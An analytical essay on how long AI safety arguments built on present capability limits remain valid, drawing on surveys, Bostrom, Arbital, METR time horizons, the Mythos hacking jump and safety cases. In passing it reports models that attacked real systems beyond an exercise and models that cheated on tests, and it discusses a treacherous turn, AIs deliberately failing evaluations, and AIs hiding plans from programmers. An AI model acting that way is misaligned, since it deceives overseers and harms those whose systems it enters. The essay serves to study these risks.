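Many experts still held the tool view in early 2025. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect AIs to have drives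 towards self-preservation and to take catastrophic risks seriously.

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

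The first statement makes the usually unstated premise explicit. It is about future AIs, and over a third of respondents accepted it. Respondents weren't asked why, so some may have had an argument for it while others were generalising from the systems they worked with. Two written answers suggest that the two sides sometimes had different systems in mind. One respondent objected that language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about language models.

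Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Of the respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about such ideas, so the gap doesn't show that learning the term changes anyone's mind. When Field gave participants short passages about AI risk, their opinions barely moved. The percentages are a rough guide to what the field believed, because the response rate was only about 10% and most of the safety researchers, who made up about a tenth of the sample, came from a single fellowship programme.

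### Warnings can go out of date too

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argues that progress has also made some of the warnings outdated. He says that in about 2015, many people expected it to be hard to build a general AI that follows human values. Developers have since built language models that are fairly general and carry out people's instructions. These models let people shut them down and don't pursue long-term goals unless someone trains them to. They can explain what an off switch does, but this knowledge hasn't given them a drive to avoid being switched off. Barnett thinks the evidence should make people noticeably more hopeful, though he doesn't claim that alignment is solved.

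Critics reply that a system's following instructions now doesn't show what it would do if it were more capable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes AI that grows safer as it gets smarter, until it is smart enough to become dangerous, which Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Barnett answers that this would matter if today's models were only pretending to be helpful, and he doesn't think they are. But Bostrom's warning also covers AI that isn't pretending. An AI meant to make its sponsor happy might sincerely do useful work until it discovers that it can achieve its goal more fully by putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

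The strength of Barnett's evidence depends on what the old warnings implied about weak systems. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, and would expect obedient models 95% of the time if it is easy. If they would also expect them 80% of the time if it is hard, seeing obedient models raises the chance that alignment is easy only from 50% to 54%. If they would expect them just 30% of the time if it is hard, the chance rises to 76%. Anyone who now says they always expected weak models to behave well should be able to point to where they said so. In his book, Bostrom did say this about the general pattern.

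The warnings also relied on an assumption about the order in which AI would gain abilities. One critic of Barnett's argument concedes that people used to imagine an AI first learning to pursue goals, perhaps in games and simulated worlds, and later acquiring general knowledge. Language models reversed that order, which the critic thinks is good for safety research because people can study knowledgeable systems before they become strong agents. The critic had become more hopeful about the technical problem but still put the chance of disaster above 50%.

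Barnett predicted that over the next few years models would become much more able to act by themselves while staying roughly as willing to accept correction. Their ability to act has grown, but Anthropic's assessment of recent incidents gives mixed evidence on the second part. In those incidents, Claude never pursued goals beyond the assigned exercise or tried to hide what it had done, and one model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real. Another kept going despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic recreated part of that situation, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. These incidents make it hard to maintain Barnett's claim that language models do what people want and almost nothing more. But the newer models did better, so the results don't show that greater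 capability always makes behaviour worse.

### Premises that a better model doesn't refute

Some premises don't depend on what current AI can do. Turing discussed one, the mathematical proof that any given digital computer must fail to answer some questions correctly, however large its memory. That result will hold for every future computer, but it gives little comfort about AI risk, because nobody has shown that people are free of such limits, and a machine needn't answer every question to be dangerous. One of Field's respondents said the pressing risk was corporations using AI unethically, a more practical premise that a more capable model wouldn't refute.

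A premise of this sort is central to *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). The three researchers expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but that doesn't shorten the clinical trials, which take years. One could test the premise by looking at how quickly hospitals, companies and regulators change. A higher score on an AI benchmark would be very little evidence either way.

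The premise depends partly on capability. People who expect superintelligence think it would overcome such obstacles, and a sufficiently capable system might replace slow organisations before they adapt. Slow adoption also doesn't protect against every danger, since the organisations whose systems Claude entered in 2026 had not adopted anything. Kapoor and colleagues don't use the premise to dismiss the risks, and they want society to become much better at withstanding them.

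The same article contains the premise that AI agents cannot "yet" do open-ended research. Kapoor and colleagues drew this conclusion after having leading agents attempt such research and write papers, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. The team plans to repeat the test regularly with better models.

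## How long does a safety argument based on present limits hold?

Repeating a test, as Kapoor's team plans to do with open-ended research, shows whether a limit on AI still holds on the day of the test. Anyone who relies on that limit for safety also needs to know roughly how long it will last, and whether an AI that behaves well while weak will still behave well once it is stronger.

### Two barrels

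Arbital's *Context disaster* compares testing an AI to drawing balls from a barrel. Barrel A is the weak AI that developers test, and barrel B is the stronger one they build later. If someone draws at random from A and every ball is white, they can use statistics to estimate how surprising a black ball from A would be, but this guarantees nothing about B.

Draws from barrel A can still be evidence about barrel B if the barrels are similar, so the argument needs a specific reason to think they differ. For example, this year's electrons and next year's are technically different barrels, but nobody has a reason to expect their masses to differ.

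Arbital's reason is that a more capable AI has more options. In its example, programmers train an AI to make people smile. While the AI is weak, it can do this only by doing its work well, so everyone is pleased with it. Then it gets some simple robots and discovers tickling. The programmers patch that behaviour, and later the AI learns about heroin. Some invented numbers show what has happened:

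| Option | Smiles | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| Do useful work | 10 | +5 |
| Tickle people | 15 | −1 |
| Give people heroin | 100 | −50 |

The AI always picks the option with the most smiles. With only the first row available, that option is good for people. With all three rows it is terrible, and deleting the tickling row makes no difference. If U is the AI's score, V is what people value (with zero meaning that nobody ran the AI), and best(Π) is the option in the set Π with the highest U, then the problem is that

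V(best(Π₁)) > 0 but V(best(Π₂)) < 0

where Π₂ is the wider set. Arbital calls this a context change: the AI goes from beneficial to harmful because it has become more capable, while its goal stays the same.

By the time the AI considers using heroin to achieve its goal, it may also know that its programmers would change that goal if it tried. It may therefore wait until they can't, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Before it learned of heroin, it had no such plan to conceal, so even a perfect record of its thoughts from that time would contain no warning.

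The example assumes an AI that pursues one fixed score as far as it can, and today's language models don't obviously work like that. The example shows that good behaviour can fail to carry over, but not how often that will happen.

### The safety test objection

An obvious response to Bostrom's warnings is that rigorous tests in a closed environment should show whether an AI is friendly before it is released. John Danaher, a lecturer in law at Galway, called this the "safety test objection".

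In a reply that Arbital quotes, Yudkowsky imagines a stranger who is due to give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, through a deal that a con man could use to rob you of ten billion. Asking the stranger for five-dollar bills on Tuesday won't help you tell whether the deal is honest. An altruist and a con man would both hand them over, and evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's mind.

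Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* compares the warning that a friendly-looking AI may have plans beyond human understanding to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless is no evidence against God, who may have reasons beyond human understanding. Danaher worries that if the warning is right, no amount of testing could ever reassure us. He sympathises with the argument and wants to repair it, and he thinks the comparison could either discredit the warning or give people a further reason to heed it.

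Arbital answers that we can expect a con man to have a warm handshake without strained reasoning, whereas explaining malaria as the work of a kind God takes a great deal of it. It also claims only that the short-term outward behaviour of an AI that can plan around its testers can't provide strong evidence. Other sources might, such as records of the AI's reasoning from before it could have learned to disguise that reasoning.

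Passing a behavioural test is still some evidence that an AI is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI is safe, a 30% chance that it is unsafe in ways the tests would catch, and a 20% chance that it is unsafe but would pass. Passing rules out the 30%, so the chance that the AI is safe rises to 50/70, or about 71%. More tests of the same kind can't raise it further. But the 20% should be close to zero for an AI that is too weak to work out what its testers want. Behavioural tests are most trustworthy for such systems, so trusting them depends on a premise about the limits of present AI.

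Karnofsky, who had proposed tool AI in 2012, later wrote about a similar premise in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*. AI systems at the time could hardly deceive their supervisors, so researchers who wanted to study deception were like doctors who could experiment only on mice. Karnofsky called this problem temporary. By June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, had to decide how to score a model's attempts to cheat on its tests. Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" may last longer, because nobody can safely run a test in which an AI really has the chance to take power. The name refers to Lear's daughters, who flattered him until he gave them his kingdom.

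If tests can't reveal every problem in advance, people have to predict some of them by reasoning. Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* recommends this, but a commenter at the end of the page objects that many of the predicted problems have never been modelled explicitly. For example, researchers worried that they did not understand how an AI could reason about itself, but according to the commenter, nobody had clearly described a level of capability at which this gap would lead to catastrophe. Such a description would give a reason to think the problem matters and help establish what the problem is. A prediction without a stated level of capability may still be true, but it is hard to check against any particular AI.

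### Putting a date on a limit

If a capability doubles every d months, and a safety argument fails once it reaches k times its present level, the argument lasts for

d × log₂(k) months

because log₂(k) is the number of doublings needed. With d = 4 and k = 8, three doublings take 12 months. If a new model then arrives with seven months' worth of progress at once, 5 months remain. These numbers are only illustrative.

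The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can work unattended. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

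Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's latest results in November. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, they show that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, with the length doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. In January, METR (2026) had published doubling times for three periods, and the choice of period changes the answer a good deal:

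| Measurement | Doubling time | How long a limit at k = 8 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Models since 2019 | 196 days | 19 months |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 13 months |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | 9 months |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 11 months |

The starting level is even less certain. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got a time horizon of 11.3 hours when it counted the model's cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it left them out, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these figures robust. At d = 4, the gap between the lowest and the highest equals more than 18 months of progress, which is longer than the limit lasts in the example.

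ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found a similar contrast after allowing for uncertainty in how long people take. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the true horizon is 2.3 times the measured one, a limit expected to hold for 12 months would hold for about 7. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

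The doubling time can also shrink. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the speed halves the doubling time, so a limit expected to last 12 months would last 6.

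People who follow the trend professionally have misjudged it. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March METR had estimated a new Claude model's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged her forecast much too conservative. A single expiry date would therefore be too precise. The formula is more useful for deciding when to test again, and the shorter estimates are a better basis for planning.

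### Sudden and smooth progress

The seven-month jump in the example has a real counterpart. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually good at hacking. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index to test the claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. In the 12-month example, a jump within that interval would leave between zero and 9 months.

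The jump was in writing exploits, code that takes advantage of a known flaw. Epoch AI found it unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above its 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

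Others saw less of a break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thought the model was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that it had still crossed a threshold into frightening hacking ability. For a safety argument, whether a model crosses the threshold matters more than how suddenly it does so, because gradual progress can also make a premise about present limits false.

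A scale can have no sharp divisions and still run from temperatures that people can survive to ones they can't. Arbital's *Harmless supernova fallacy* illustrates this with a parody in which someone argues that, because temperature is continuous and there is no exact point at which things become "super" hot, a supernova only calls for better versions of existing heat-resistant materials. Arbital calls this mistake "continuous, therefore harmless".

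Smooth progress in a skill can also produce a fairly abrupt change in what an AI can do with it. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must work, and an AI has the same chance of completing each step, independent of the others. If that chance is 80%, the attack succeeds about 1% of the time. The success rate rises to 12% if the chance is 90%, 36% if it is 95%, and 82% if it is 99%.

A reader of the supernova page objected that it quotes no real discussion, so the fallacy could be a straw man, and that it only groups several known fallacies under a new name. The first objection is fair. In the nearest recent case, Epoch AI says sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar hacking scores and that its launch caused no catastrophe. But those sceptics argued from precedent rather than continuity, and Epoch AI doesn't name them either. The parody also doesn't address a better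 argument for finding smooth progress reassuring, which is that it gives people warning signs and time to respond. That is true, provided someone is watching for the signs and has decided what to do when they appear.

### Giving a premise an expiry condition

In *Distinguish which advanced-agent properties lead to the foreseeable difficulty* (June 2016), Yudkowsky recommends that anyone who predicts dangerous behaviour from an AI should name the kind of advancement that would produce it. If the prediction is that an AI will give people heroin to make them smile, the advancement might be that it understands what drugs do and can get hold of them. People who argue that an AI is safe can use the same description as the condition under which their argument stops holding.

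Safety cases, which are written arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, put this into practice. The simplest kind contains an inability argument: the system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer and colleagues, lists what such an argument has to establish:

- A red team, meaning people hired to think like attackers, has found the ways in which the AI could cause unacceptable harm.
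- The team is about as good at finding them as the AI's users, or the AI itself, would be.
- The team has designed test tasks that an AI would have to be able to do in order to cause the harm.
- The AI fails those tasks even after extra training on them.
- Extra training reliably brings out whatever ability the AI has.
- The AI will still fail the tasks if it learns or changes while it is in use.

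The last item is a premise about the future, but it has to hold only while the system is in use. That makes it far easier to defend than "AI will never be able to do this". It also means the developer has to make the argument again for every new model.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected the first safety cases to rely on inability arguments, which hold that a system isn't capable enough to cause the harm in question, and later ones to need other arguments as systems crossed dangerous thresholds. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (November 2024), by Goemans and colleagues, set out what an inability argument about hacking might look like. Seventeen months later, Anthropic held back a model from general release because it was too good at hacking.

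AI companies have built similar conditions into their safety policies. The policies set capability thresholds, such as being able to give a beginner serious help with a biological weapon, and commit the company to stronger precautions once a model reaches one.

### From "it cannot" to "it is prevented"

Until spring 2025, Anthropic could base a safety argument on the premise that its models would not give people with basic technical training significant help in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could no longer clearly rule out such help. It had not established that the model could provide it, but added stronger precautions anyway, including filters to block dangerous answers and better security against theft of the model.

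The same thing happened with hacking in 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in their own software under Project Glasswing. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy think tank IAPS, describes the restriction as a way to reduce the risks of broad access. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

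The argument had changed from "the model cannot do this" to "the model can do this, but we prevent it". Both may be good reasons to think a product is safe, but they need different evidence. *Safety Cases* defines an inability argument as one that would hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. Prevention depends on who has access, how often people get past the filters, how well the company guards the model against theft, and whether the safeguards are switched on. The safeguards were off during the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, so a test of the public product would have provided little evidence about those incidents.

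Prevention can also stop working. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, models on the trend would match it about seven months later, and other companies would decide who could use some of them. Restricting one model mainly gives people time to make repairs, which still help when the next such model arrives.

### What threshold tests can miss

A test may be too easy to show a difference between two models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked alike on several benchmarks because both scored close to the maximum, and Epoch AI could see the gap only after harder benchmarks were released. Some evaluators had also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was about as good as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger.

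The test tasks may leave out the way a model could cause harm. Two companies in Project Glasswing reported that Mythos Preview could chain several minor flaws into a serious attack, which a test that scores each flaw separately would overlook. A low success rate can also mislead, because an attacker who needs only one success has an 88% chance of getting it in 20 independent attempts, even if the model fails nine times in ten. And an AI that understood its situation could fail on purpose. Bostrom expected that an unfriendly AI might hide some of its abilities, in which case failing a task would not show that it lacked the ability.

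Even with good tests, someone has to decide that a model has crossed the threshold. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company will treat it as met when overall progress is twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In autumn 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and concluded that Anthropic had probably met the threshold already. Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.
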